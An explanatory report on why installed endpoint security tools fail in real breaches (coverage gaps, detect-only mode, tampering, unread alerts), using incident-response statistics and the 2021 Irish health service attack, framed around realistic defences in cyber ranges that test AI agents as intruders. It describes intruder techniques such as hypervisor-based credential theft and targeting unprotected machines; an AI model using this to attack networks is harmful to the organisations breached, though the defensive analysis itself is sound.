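# Misconfigured, disabled and detect-only security tools in real breaches, and what they mean for AI cyber ranges

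## How endpoint security tools work and how they fail while installed

Endpoint security protects the individual machines on a network, or endpoints, such as laptops, desktops, servers and phones. Organisations buy endpoint security software from companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, but intruders still break into some of them. Sometimes the software is not good enough to stop the attack. In other breaches, it could have stopped or exposed the intruder, but nobody had installed it on the affected machine, an administrator had set it to record attacks without blocking them, the intruder had switched it off, or nobody read its alert.

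### What each tool does

Antivirus, the oldest of these tools, compares files and running programs with signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious software, and blocks or quarantines whatever matches. Vendors keep adding signatures, but an intruder can rewrite a program until none of them match, so newer products also check for suspicious behaviour.

An endpoint agent is security software that runs on a single computer or server, monitors it and can act on it. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* (2020), a set of US government-backed requirements for certifying such products, requires an agent to report at least account logins, each new process (a running program), the code libraries that processes load, and the names of new files. The agents send this data to a central server, and the whole system is called endpoint detection and response, or EDR. It records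 activity, raises alerts, and can block actions or cut a machine off from the network. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), the White House memorandum that told US agencies to adopt EDR, described it as continuous monitoring plus "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities". Vendors often sell antivirus and EDR in one agent.

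A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers logs from firewalls, servers, applications and the EDR, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and raises alerts on what stands out. Pooling the logs can help reveal an attack whose steps, such as a login on one machine and a new process on another, may each look harmless alone.

A security operations team triages alerts, which means reading them, judging how serious they are and passing on those that need action. The US Department of Justice's *Endpoint Protection Platform (EPP) Management* advertises a centre that does this around the clock. Organisations without the staff can pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which outside analysts watch the customer's tools and respond to attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a SIEM is not a "set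 and forget" tool and advises organisations that run their own to dedicate several people to it full-time.

### One suspicious action, from the machine to a person

Suppose an intruder has taken over an employee's Windows computer with a phishing email and now wants passwords for the rest of the network. After a user signs in, Windows keeps their credentials in the memory of a process called LSASS. The intruder runs a program that requests permission from Windows to read that memory.

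Microsoft Defender has an "attack surface reduction" rule for this. Each such rule targets one kind of behaviour that intruders commonly abuse. Microsoft's *Recommendations for deploying the latest attack surface reduction rules for maximum impact* (2019) lists three settings for these rules: off, audit and block. In block mode, Windows refuses the request. Audit mode is Microsoft's name for detect-only mode (other vendors say monitor or log-only), in which the agent records the request but lets it through.

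The record then goes to the EDR server, where software determines whether to raise an alert. Under the NIAP requirements, an alert must include an initial severity and a timeline of events. The alert appears on a dashboard, and perhaps in the SIEM, and an analyst opens it. The analyst must work out whether the program was stealing credentials or was one of the many legitimate programs that also access LSASS. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction FAQ* says its LSASS rule "can be especially noisy" for this reason. If the analyst decides the threat is real, they isolate the machine and reset the passwords. In detect-only mode, the intruder already has the credentials by then, so the analyst has to act before the intruder's next move.

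Some products can shorten this path. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) notes that Microsoft Defender also has an automated layer that can contain user accounts and isolate machines without waiting for an analyst, and that Microsoft sets it to full automation by default. "Detect-only" describes individual settings, so an organisation can have its rules in detect-only mode and still have a product that blocks some things.

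### The conditions for stopping an attack

Several things must be true at once for the software, or the people behind it, to stop the theft in this example.

| What must hold | Name of the failure | Who usually causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has an agent | Missing (a coverage gap) | The defender |
| The agent is running | Switched off | The intruder, sometimes the defender |
| The agent and its signatures are current | Outdated | The defender |
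| A rule covers the action | No rule, or an exclusion | The vendor or the defender |
| The rule is in block mode, or a person responds in time | Detect-only | The defender |
| Someone reads the alert and acts on it | Unread | The defender |

Coverage gaps are common enough that Young's memorandum gave agencies 120 days to look for them in the EDR they already had. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate gives an example from log collection, in which an organisation gathers logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that manage accounts on a Windows network, and has a blind spot on the other two. Some gaps are deliberate. The same guidance accepts that an organisation may, after assessing the risk, collect logs from only some of its desktops.

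An agent can also be installed but provide little protection. Antivirus cannot recognise newer malicious programs if its signatures stop updating. According to Microsoft, its attack surface reduction rules work only on devices that run a supported version of Windows and use Microsoft Defender, so a rule may appear in a company's central settings but have no effect on some of its machines.

Intruders tamper with these tools, meaning that they disable, remove or weaken the tools or their logs during an attack. NCC Group's *Conti-nuation*, which covers ransomware cases the security firm investigated, describes operators who gained access and then tried to remove the victim's antivirus with batch scripts. NIAP requires the EDR server to raise an alert when an agent's enrolment status changes, but this is only a partial safeguard because someone has to read the alert.

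Careful administration cannot fully fix gaps in the detection rules themselves. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, who found that the rules of three products covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. Even when the rules covered a technique, they did not necessarily catch every real attack that used it. Administrators create more gaps when they add exclusions for business software. Microsoft's rules neither block nor record anything for an excluded program, which is worse for that program than detect-only mode.

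The volume of alerts helps explain why some go unread. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of network alerts by Yang and colleagues, in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and only 0.01% came from true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. That ratio may not hold for EDR alerts. But the Australian Signals Directorate describes the same problem with SIEMs, and says that collecting too much is a more common mistake than collecting too little. Teams then suffer "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or respond late.

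A rough formula shows how the conditions combine. Write *b* for the share of rules in block mode and *r* for the chance that a person reads an alert and responds in time. Then, for a single action:

P(stopped) = P(agent present) × P(running and current) × P(rule covers it) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *r*]

If the first three terms are each 0.9, an invented value, the chance of stopping the action is about 73% when every rule is in block mode. It falls to about 15% when every rule is in detect-only mode and *r* is 0.2.

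A real intrusion takes many actions, which gives the defender more chances. Over five actions, those figures would rise to more than 99% and about 55% if the outcomes were independent. The real increase is smaller because configuration failures tend to occur together. A machine without an agent has none for all five actions, and a company that leaves one rule in detect-only mode has probably left others there too.

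### Why defenders choose detect-only mode

Detect-only mode is often a sensible choice, even though those numbers can make it look like negligence. Security software makes mistakes, and in block mode those mistakes break things.

On 13 January 2023, Microsoft released a faulty Defender update. Woodgate (2023) explained for Microsoft, in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, that a rule meant to stop Office macros from making certain calls to Windows had begun to match harmless files and delete them. Most were shortcuts used to start programs. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* lists Chrome, Firefox, Slack and Adobe Acrobat among the programs affected. Customers who did not have the rule in block mode lost nothing, so administrators who had to restore shortcuts had a reason to be wary of block mode.

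Such errors still happen. *Safe Link spinnt* (WinFuture, September 2026) reported that Defender was classifying ordinary Google links as malware and keeping users from their own searches. The fault was in the product's link checker, not an endpoint agent, but the disruption to users is of the same kind. Errors can do more harm when the response is automated. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured response system may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate it, which can disrupt the organisation's core services. Managers of a hospital or factory may worry more about that disruption than about a possible intrusion.

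So vendors tell customers to begin in detect-only mode. Prinos and Brush report that Microsoft recommends starting every policy in audit mode, watching the false alarms for 30 days, adding exclusions for business applications, and only then moving to block. Microsoft's own FAQ is slightly looser, saying that "about 30 days" should give a good baseline and that customers can typically put three of the rules, including the LSASS rule, straight into block mode. It warns that one of the three can interfere with Microsoft's Configuration Manager, which many companies use to administer their computers, and needs extensive testing first. All the other rules require a period in audit mode. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules overview* points administrators to an estimate of the percentage of their devices that could run a rule in block mode without harming productivity.

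### How a temporary setting becomes permanent

Detect-only mode does not expire, so a planned thirty days, which would matter little, can run longer. To end it, someone has to review the records, write the exclusions, change the rule to block and deal with the complaints. Microsoft advises large organisations to divide their machines into "rings" and repeat the audit, review and switch to block mode for each. The last step in each ring is to disable problematic rules or return them to audit mode, although the same page says that exclusions are the better remedy.

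Moving a rule from log-only to block also takes more work than moving it back. Prinos and Brush, who work for a company that sells automated attack testing, built a cost model around Microsoft's schedule. In it, an upgrade to block uses five times as much of the model's budget as a downgrade, because they reason that upgrades take engineers weeks and downgrades take days. The budget allows three upgrades a round. If a round corresponds to one 30-day cycle, the 19 attack surface reduction rules in their catalogue would need about seven months. These are modelling assumptions that nobody measured in real companies, but the direction of the difference is hard to dispute.

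The January 2023 episode is a small example of the same drift. Microsoft told administrators they could switch the faulty rule to audit mode as a stopgap, and released a corrected update within about a day. Woodgate then told those who had followed the advice that they could "now safely turn on block mode". The update did not switch the rule back automatically, so any administrator who missed the post, or did not want to risk block mode again, kept a detect-only rule from then on. The number who did so is unknown.

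CIAOPS's *Making Attack Surface Reduction Rules Actually Work in Microsoft 365*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a familiar type of company that leaves the rules in audit mode forever because "it caused issues once". This is one consultant's impression, with no count to support it. However, Microsoft itself suggests in its FAQ that organisations which update their software frequently might keep one of the rules in audit mode. That rule blocks programs that are too new or too rare to have a reputation.

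This kind of drift goes unnoticed until there is a breach. If a rule in block mode misfires, users call to complain the same morning, but a detect-only rule that lets an intruder through may only add a line to a log. In the 2021 attack on the Irish health service, for example, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) found that antivirus in monitor mode had detected the intruder's tools without blocking them.

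### The question for cyber ranges

A cyber range is a network built for carrying out attacks and measuring the results without harming anyone. Some are very small; Prinos and Brush used eight machines. Researchers increasingly use ranges to find out what AI agents can do as intruders. These agents are programs built on language models that choose and carry out most of the steps of an attack themselves. The range's designers decide what defences the AI agent meets. In a fully configured range, every machine has an up-to-date endpoint agent in block mode, and a person or program acts on every alert.

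Real defences may often be partly broken in the ways described above. If so, what can we infer about an AI agent's chances against a real organisation from its failure in a fully configured range?

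## What incident responders' case collections show

Organisations usually call in incident responders when they discover a breach they cannot handle alone. These specialists work out how the intruder got in, remove the intruder and help restore the systems. The larger firms handle hundreds of cases a year and publish statistics on them, including how often they found machines without a security agent or organisations that had not kept logs. The statistics cover only breached organisations and come from companies that sell security products, which limits how far they apply to other networks.

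### Machines without an agent

*Nowhere, man* (2026) is the latest yearly report from Sophos, a British company that sells endpoint agents and managed detection and response (MDR). It covers 661 cases that its teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. About 69% involved MDR customers, whose networks Sophos analysts were already watching. The other 31% came from the incident response (IR) teams, which organisations call when they suspect a breach. Most of the organisations were small; 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% had 250 or fewer.

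Sophos found unprotected systems in 29.35% of the cases, which works out to 194. Because this is a share of cases rather than machines, a company missing agents on 60 of its 2,000 machines counts the same as one with no agents at all. The figure also doesn't show whether the intruder touched the unprotected machines.

Given that, 29% is surprisingly low. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine in a 100-machine company independently has a 97% chance of running an agent. The chance that all 100 have one is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 95% of such companies would have at least one machine without an agent. For that share to fall to 29%, coverage would have to be about 99.65%. Some small companies may manage this, and real gaps cluster, since a company is more likely to forget a whole branch office than scattered laptops. But responders probably don't check every machine either. If they record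 only the machines without agents that they come across while tracing the intruder, the share of breached organisations with at least one is higher than 29%.

An organisation may not know which of its machines lack security tools. *From the field to the report and back again*, by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, lists incomplete asset inventories among the weaknesses that its responders keep finding. A coverage rate of 97% usually means 97% of the machines on the inventory, so a forgotten server is counted neither as an unprotected machine nor in the total.

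A few machines without a security agent can put files on protected machines at risk. *It takes two* (Shier, Gunn and Wood, 2025), the previous edition of the Sophos report, describes "remote ransomware", in which the intruder runs the encryption program on a machine without an agent and uses it to encrypt files on other machines. Because the program never runs on the protected machines, the tools there can observe only files leaving over the network and coming back changed. Shier and colleagues give this as one major reason why MDR customers still suffer ransomware. They also report that such attacks have become more common since 2022, although their text and a chart caption differ on whether the 2024 total was 141% above the 2022 total or 141% of it.

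An intruder can also look for a machine without a security agent. If 3% of machines lack one, an intruder who reaches 20 machines at random has a 46% chance of finding at least one unprotected machine. The formula in the previous section treated the chance that an agent is present as fixed, but if intruders can choose which machine to work from, that chance falls as they reach more machines.

The drop in the rate of unprotected systems to 29%, from 40% in the 2025 edition (413 cases from 2024), may partly reflect a change in the IR cases. The wording of the finding is the same in both editions, and MDR customers made up about 70% of cases in both. But Sophos had bought another security firm, Secureworks, and added its cases. It had also begun to sell incident response by the hour, which brought in many small investigations of hijacked Microsoft 365 accounts, where responders may have had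 little reason to look at individual machines.

The new kinds of case probably explain part of the drop, but not all of it. If the other cases still had a 40% rate, explaining the whole drop would require about 176 of the 661 cases to be ones in which nobody was in a position to find an unprotected machine. The IR teams handled only about 205 cases in total. The new kinds of case could explain more of the drop if IR cases used to have a much higher rate than MDR cases, but neither edition splits the figure between the two groups.

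### Devices that cannot run an agent

Some devices lack coverage because no security agent exists for them, which is not the administrator's fault. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, has the most detail on these gaps. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives its results as percentages, without the number of cases.

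One group of such devices sits at the edge of the network: firewalls, routers and the VPN gateways that employees use to connect from home. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same data for Google, that these devices typically lack EDR. Mandiant tracked a suspected Chinese espionage group, UNC6201, that installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor on these appliances from several manufacturers. The group probably captured valid passwords on the appliance and then used them to log in to the servers that run the victim's virtual machines.

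Those servers are the other large gap. A hypervisor is software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer, and it often has its own operating system that EDR products will not run on. Mandiant describes how an intruder who controls the hypervisor can steal password hashes without alerting EDR. Every Windows network has domain controllers, servers which hold a database of all users' password hashes. Opening that database on the domain controller itself is likely to set off an alert, since modern EDR products all watch for it. From the hypervisor, an intruder can instead take a snapshot of the running domain controller, attach the copied disk to their own virtual machine, and read the database there. The EDR agent inside the domain controller records none of this, even though it is running, up to date and in block mode.

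Ransomware crews use control of the hypervisor to encrypt the files that hold its virtual disks, which disables every virtual machine at once without running anything inside them. Akira, the ransomware Mandiant saw most often in 2025, can attack virtual infrastructure. Some intruders also created new virtual machines that had no security agent and didn't appear in the victim's inventory. One intruder started the machine in a way that kept it off the hypervisor's own list.

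Mandiant does not publish the share of its cases that involved a hypervisor or an edge device, but a companion essay to the Sophos report, Sophos' *アクティブアドバーサリーレポート* (2026), gives related figures. Only 16% of the incidents in the collection began with an exploited software vulnerability, but 52% of the exploited vulnerabilities were in security appliances. The SonicWall firewall flaw accounted for about two-thirds of the 52 cases in which Sophos could confirm the vulnerability used, so one manufacturer's bad year strongly affects these figures.

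A cyber range can have a security agent on every machine and still leave out a route that real intruders take. A range with only Windows computers, for example, has no hypervisor for an intruder to attack and no firewall to hide in.

### Missing logs

Logs feed a SIEM during an attack and let responders reconstruct it afterwards. Shier and colleagues found logs missing in 47% of the 2024 cases. The rate was 66% for IR cases and 39% for MDR cases. Logs were unavailable in 20% of all cases, the intruder had cleared them in 17%, and the organisation had not kept them long enough in 7%.

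The 2026 edition gives no overall rate for missing logs, but Sophos ranks them between the lack of multifactor authentication, at 59%, and unprotected systems, at 29%, so the rate lies somewhere in that range. Unavailability remained the main cause. Retention problems doubled, largely because of firewalls that keep logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. The median incident response case in that edition went undetected for five days. In at least half of the cases, a firewall with 24 hours of storage would have overwritten the record of the break-in before anyone detected it. With seven days of storage, responders would have had about two days to collect the logs in the median case.

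Longer intrusions can outlast even long log retention periods. Mandiant puts the average dwell time in its BRICKSTORM cases at 393 days, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days to save money. Even 360 days of logs would not cover the start of an intrusion that long. EDR products often keep alerts for 180 days or more, but typically keep the detailed record of processes and logins for only 7 to 30 days. They may therefore have recorded the intruder's first commands and deleted them about a year before anyone discovered the intrusion.

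BRICKSTORM is an extreme case, though. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, about 62% of intrusions were discovered within a month and fewer than 12% lasted more than six months, so ninety days of logs would cover most of them. The retention periods are also Mandiant's description of common practice, not figures tallied from its clients.

Missing logs weaken the other statistics in these reports. Sophos puts 42% of its cases under "compromised credentials" without knowing how the intruder obtained them, and says that too many cases lack the data to be more specific. It confirmed data theft in about 50% of ransomware cases and suspected it in another 4%, and missing firewall logs were a frequent reason for the doubt. Missing logs must also affect any count of tool failures, because without them a responder may be unable to tell whether an agent missed the intruder, recorded the intrusion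 without blocking it, or raised an alert that nobody opened.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the closest measure in these reports of whether the defences, taken together, led anyone to the intruder. The median was 3 days in the 2026 Sophos collection and 14 days in Mandiant's, probably mostly because their clients and the intruders differ. Sophos works mainly for small organisations, while Mandiant investigates more espionage, as well as North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The median dwell time for each of these two types of case was 122 days.

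The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, meaning how long an intruder goes undetected, was 11 days in 2024 and has since risen. Mandiant thinks the rise likely reflects the number of long, quiet intrusions rather than slower defenders. Over a longer period, the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023.

The Sophos series is harder to read as a trend. The overall median fell from four days to two in the 2025 edition, but SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, attributed that drop to including MDR cases. Sophos' data for the four years before 2024 came from IR cases alone. The overall median then rose to three days, which Sophos describes as stabilising and, a sentence later, as a decrease. The median for IR cases alone fell from seven days to five, but Sophos added Secureworks and the hourly investigations to that group.

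Mandiant also counts who noticed first:

| Who first noticed the breach (2025) | All investigations | Ransomware only | Median dwell time, all investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% | 9 days |
| An outside party, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 15% | 25 days |
| The intruder, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 44% | 7 days |

Organisations found the intruder themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, someone else told them before their own staff, with whatever tools they had, found the intruder. The 48% figure does not separate the kinds of failure, which range from a missing agent to an unread alert.

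Mandiant thinks unread alerts are a serious problem, although it gives no count of them. It describes security teams whose alerts pile up until somebody closes them in bulk without proper analysis. Minor alerts, such as one for a single employee downloading a common piece of malware, are the most likely to be closed this way. Ignoring them has become more dangerous because the criminals who break in often pass the access to a second group that specialises in ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may still wait before it starts work. In one 2025 case, it took control about 70 minutes after the first malware appeared on the machine and began exploring the network some 45 minutes later. The attack would have been easiest to stop in those two hours, before it led to terabytes of stolen data,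 destroyed backups and ransomware.

Another Mandiant case is close to an experiment on the value of reading alerts, because the same company was breached twice in the same way. An employee followed a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored copy of a well-known remote-login program. The criminals behind the program passed the access to a ransomware group, which stole a large amount of customer data and encrypted systems across the company. While Mandiant was still helping with the recovery, someone at the company ran a second doctored program. The same criminals got in again and passed the access to a different group. This time the security team caught the intruders trying to steal passwords and removed them within two hours, which Mandiant credits to the team's heightened vigilance. However, the second group may have been less skilled, and the company already had professional responders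 on hand.

Intruders appear to time their attacks for hours when few security teams can stay vigilant. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments took place outside business hours, compared with the 70% expected from random timing, since the hours from 8am to 6pm on weekdays make up only 30% of the week. A narrower window gives better evidence. In 321 cases from 2023 to 2025 with a known starting time, 37% of attacks began between 11pm and 3am, compared with the 17% expected by chance. For a company whose analysts go home in the evening, the chance that a person responds in time (*r* in the previous section's formula) is therefore lower during a real attack than its average over the day.

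### Customers with and without outside analysts

Sophos has cases from companies that pay it to watch their networks and from companies that call it afterwards, so it can compare them.

| Measure | MDR cases | IR cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, 2026 edition | 2 days | 5 days |
| Logs missing, 2025 edition | 39% | 66% |
| Ransomware as the type of attack, 2025 edition | 29% | 65% |
| Median dwell time in ransomware cases, 2025 edition | 3 days | 4 days |
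| Multifactor authentication unavailable, 2025 edition | 62% | 66% |

Shier and colleagues expected MDR customers to do better, and they interpret the differences as a measure of the value of active monitoring. They say analysts investigate suspicious events sooner and stop some ransomware attacks before encryption starts, so those cases are classified as "network breach" instead of "ransomware". The analysts also isolate affected machines when the customer has authorised it, which keeps the intruder from spreading.

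This is probably part of the answer, but the two groups' cases also enter the collection in different ways. An MDR case begins when an analyst notices something, while an IR case usually begins when the victim does, and a victim without analysts mostly notices attacks that do obvious damage. That difference alone can produce a gap. In an example with invented numbers, 100 intruders enter the networks of each group. In both groups, 60 give up after a day and 40 deploy ransomware on day five. The MDR analysts detect the 60 on the first day but miss the 40 until the encryption starts. The unmonitored companies never learn of the 60 and call for help with the 40. The MDR group then has a median dwell time of one day and a ransomware rate of 40%, while the IR group has a median of five days and a rate of 100%, even though the analysts prevented no harm.

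Comparing only ransomware cases reduces the problem, because victims in both groups are almost certain to notice ransomware. The gap in dwell time then shrinks to one day. However, the ransomware cases among MDR customers are the ones that the analysts failed to stop, so this comparison is unfair to MDR.

Companies that buy MDR may also be more careful in general, and would have had fewer disasters anyway. The figures for multifactor authentication count somewhat against this, because it is a basic precaution and MDR customers were barely more likely to use it. They did have far fewer missing logs, but that may be because the service has to collect logs to work.

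MDR also does not protect a customer that cannot act on the advice. Shier and colleagues describe a company that suffered three breaches through the same VPN appliance, whose software was many years out of date. In the second breach, the Sophos team responded to the alerts in time and expelled the intruder. It then told the company to update the appliance urgently and switch off the VPN in the meantime. The company said the update would take two months and the VPN was too important to switch off. Nine days later, an intruder came back through the VPN, using an account that criminals had controlled since the first breach 14 months earlier, shut down the security software and encrypted everything.

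### Broader counts of preventable gaps

Other responders publish higher figures for broader categories. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that its Unit 42 team handled in 2025, mostly at large organisations whose own security staff had asked for help. In over 90% of these incidents, preventable gaps "materially enabled" the intrusion.

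The nine-in-ten figure covers much more than misconfigured security tools. It includes limited visibility, controls applied inconsistently across an organisation, and accounts with more access than they needed. Weaknesses in accounts and logins played a material role in almost 90% of the same investigations, so they could account for nearly the whole figure on their own. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an endpoint agent was missing or badly set up.

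Palo Alto Networks also reports, from a separate analysis of more than 680,000 cloud identities, that 99% had excessive permissions. A defect this common will turn up in nearly every breach, whether or not it contributed. Unit 42's "materially enabled" is a stronger claim than "present", because it means investigators judged that the gap contributed to the breach. But they made that judgement in hindsight, and after almost any break-in, investigators can point to a setting that would have prevented it.

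Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) uses a narrower category and gets a much lower figure, with vulnerable or exposed infrastructure appearing in 25% of that quarter's engagements. In one of them, which Talos links with moderate confidence to the Rhysida ransomware group, the intruder benefited from exposed remote-management ports, service accounts with too many privileges and critical gaps in logging. Quarterly figures vary a lot. *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports that abuse of authentication rose from 35% of engagements to 65% in the next three months. A different set of clients could explain much of that rise, since defences across the economy do not change that fast, though some of it may reflect a real change in intruders' habits.

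### From breached networks to all networks

The 29% from Sophos does not measure how common coverage gaps are among organisations in general, because organisations with a gap are more likely to be breached and so appear in the collection more often.

In an invented example of this effect, 1,000 of 10,000 networks have some defect. Each year, attackers breach 5% of the networks with the defect (50) and 1% of the rest (90). Responders who investigated all 140 breaches would find the defect in about 36% of them, although only 10% of all networks have it.

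The calculation also runs backwards. If *s* is the share of breached networks with the defect, and *k* is how many times likelier such a network is to end up in the collection, then the share of all networks with the defect is

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

With the Sophos figure of 29.35% for *s*, the answer depends almost entirely on *k*, which nobody has measured:

| *k* (assumed) | Share of all networks with unprotected systems |
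|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |

*k* could be below 1, meaning that networks with bare machines appear in the collection less often than others, because a breach only becomes a case if somebody discovers it. A company with few agents and no logs may never learn that an intruder copied its files and left, and so never call a responder. An attack that an agent blocks at the first step doesn't become a case either, which raises *k*.

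Which share matters depends on the intruder. The share among all networks is the better guide for an intruder who wants a particular company's secrets, because they have to deal with whatever defences that company has. A ransomware crew that tries hundreds of companies and continues wherever it gets in will end up mostly in weakly defended ones, so the defences it meets will look more like those in the responders' files.

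All of these firms sell remedies for the failures they count, and Shier and colleagues admit that their advice to leave the fighting to experts may sound self-serving. The raw counts are probably sound. Sophos publishes a redacted version of its dataset, which now covers 2022 to 2025, so that outsiders can check the arithmetic. Sophos also shares its data with Verizon for Verizon's widely quoted annual breach report, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were independent.

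Commercial interest is more likely to affect which counts get published. A company that sells endpoint agents has much more reason to report how many victims had machines without one than how many ran its agent in detect-only mode or how many of its alerts went unread. Neither Sophos nor Mandiant gives a rate for misconfigured or detect-only agents. This may also be because a product with dozens of separate rules has no single mode for a responder to record, and because the logs that would show how it was configured are often missing. PwC learned that the Irish health service's antivirus was in monitor mode through a detailed investigation of that one breach. It is unknown how many of the cases in these collections were similar.

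## What investigations of single breaches show

Investigators who spend months on one breach can interview staff, read their emails and check how each security tool was set up. Most organisations keep the resulting reports private. The reports on the five cases below are public because the victim was a public body, or because a regulator or legislature intervened.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

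Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) provides the country's public health services. In 2021 it had 54 acute hospitals, more than 70,000 devices and about 130,000 staff. About 350 people ran its IT. PwC, which the HSE's board hired to review that year's cyberattack, counted only about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, two of them students. The hospitals shared a national network with few internal barriers. This gave staff easy access to the applications they needed, but it also let an intruder move around easily.

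On 16 March 2021, an HSE employee received a phishing email with a malicious Excel file attached. Four emails with the same subject line had reached the same person since December without infecting the computer. The employee opened the Excel file on 18 March, and the malware inside gave the intruder access to the workstation. By 23 March, the intruder had set up this access to survive a restart.

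On 31 March, the antivirus on the workstation detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for simulating attacks, and criminals use it to control machines remotely. Mimikatz extracts passwords from Windows, including from the LSASS process described earlier. Because the antivirus was in monitor mode, it recorded the malicious commands and let them run. The HSE did not open an investigation.

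The workstation's antivirus signatures were also more than a year old, but the antivirus still detected both tools, probably because they had been in circulation for years. Its mode therefore mattered more that day than the age of its signatures.

Investigators found no significant activity by the intruder between 1 April and 6 May. They attributed the break-in and the later ransomware to two different groups. On 7 May, the intruder installed more malware on the workstation, mapped the network, and began using administrator accounts and taking over servers. The HSE had also configured the antivirus on the servers only to monitor. It detected Cobalt Strike on six of them that day and on several more over the following days.

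Nobody at the HSE noticed these alerts until a company that supplied its security products pointed them out. On 12 May, the company emailed the HSE's security operations team about two servers and asked for a full scan, which the team ran. On 13 May, it wrote again that threats on at least 16 systems had gone unhandled since 7 May. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The HSE already had a contract for emergency incident response but did not use it.

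The HSE also misread a warning from one of its hospitals, which PwC calls Hospital A. On the evening of 12 May, Hospital A reported that an intruder had compromised its network and that the activity seemed to come from the HSE. HSE staff traced the addresses to two of their own servers, but concluded on 13 May that the HSE was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". They did not connect the hospital's warning with the antivirus alerts.

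At about 1am on 14 May, the intruder ran the Conti ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals. Investigators found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, and the true number was probably higher. The HSE switched off all its IT systems. That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, and staff went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, even though the criminals released a decryption key on 20 May.

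The antivirus was also missing from some machines, badly configured on some workstations, and unmonitored for part of the day. The HSE therefore had a coverage gap, outdated agents, detect-only mode and unread alerts at the same time. This is only one organisation, but its case fits the earlier suggestion that these failures tend to occur together, since the same small and overstretched staff were responsible for preventing all of them.

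A chart in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the HSE's 57 days to detection with an average of 207 days. The HSE discovered the intrusion because the intruder encrypted its files, not because its defences worked, so the shorter time is not evidence of better detection.

### Organisations that stopped the same intruder

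Single-breach reports seldom describe attacks that failed. The Irish case is an exception because the intruder reached nine organisations within a few days, and two of them, Hospital A and the Department of Health, kept the ransomware off all or most of their machines. The Department of Health is a government ministry separate from the HSE.

| Organisation | What it learned before 14 May | What people did | Ransomware |
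|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Antivirus detections from 31 March, then on servers from 7 May | Ran scans and restarted servers | Ran widely |
| Hospital C | Cobalt Strike on two systems, 10 May | Asked a security supplier, which called the risk low | Ran |
| Hospital A | Malware on several systems, 11 May | Hired incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords, changed the firewall | Did not run |
| Department of Health | Warning from a security supplier, 13 May | Hired incident responders, who installed EDR on most machines | Blocked on most machines |

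The most useful comparison is between Hospital A and Hospital C, which both had antivirus that detected the intruder's tools and both noticed within about a day. Hospital C's supplier reasoned that the antivirus had already dealt with the threat, but PwC's timeline records that the antivirus failed to quarantine the files. The supplier's advice would have been poor even if the files had gone, because one of the affected machines was a domain controller. An intruder who can put Cobalt Strike there has usually already obtained powerful accounts, and deleting the program does not take those accounts away. Hospital A's antivirus did delete the malware, but the hospital still treated the alert as a sign that someone was inside its network.

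A security tool in block mode can stop much of an attack even when it is installed at the last minute. The Department of Health's responders installed EDR on 13 May, and it stopped the ransomware from running on most of the department's machines, including its critical servers. PwC relied on an interview with Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre and a government statement instead of reviewing this attack itself, so this account has less detail than the others.

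Neither success was complete. The intruder browsed folders and opened files at Hospital A before the hospital contained the activity. Hospital A was also one of the five centres where radiotherapy stopped, presumably because it relied on national systems that the HSE had shut down. Its task was also easier than the HSE's, because the intruder had been in its network for about a day when the hospital called for help, compared with eight weeks in the HSE's network by the time of the encryption.

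PwC concluded that the HSE would likely have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as these two organisations did. This conclusion is better supported than most claims about what might have happened, because the two organisations faced the same intruder in the same week and largely escaped.

Block mode on the first workstation on 31 March might have delayed the criminals and forced them to find another way in, but it is hard to claim more than that. They had sent the same employee five phishing emails, so they would probably have tried again after a blocked command. PwC did not conclude that block mode there would have been enough, and it argued that antivirus alone is not sufficient against the tools that ransomware groups use.

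### A US agency that missed an alert

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), published lessons from helping a large, unnamed federal agency respond to a breach in 2024. The intruders got in through a critical flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps and other geographic data online. GeoServer's developers disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2024, and the intruders used it to take over one of the agency's public servers on 11 July.

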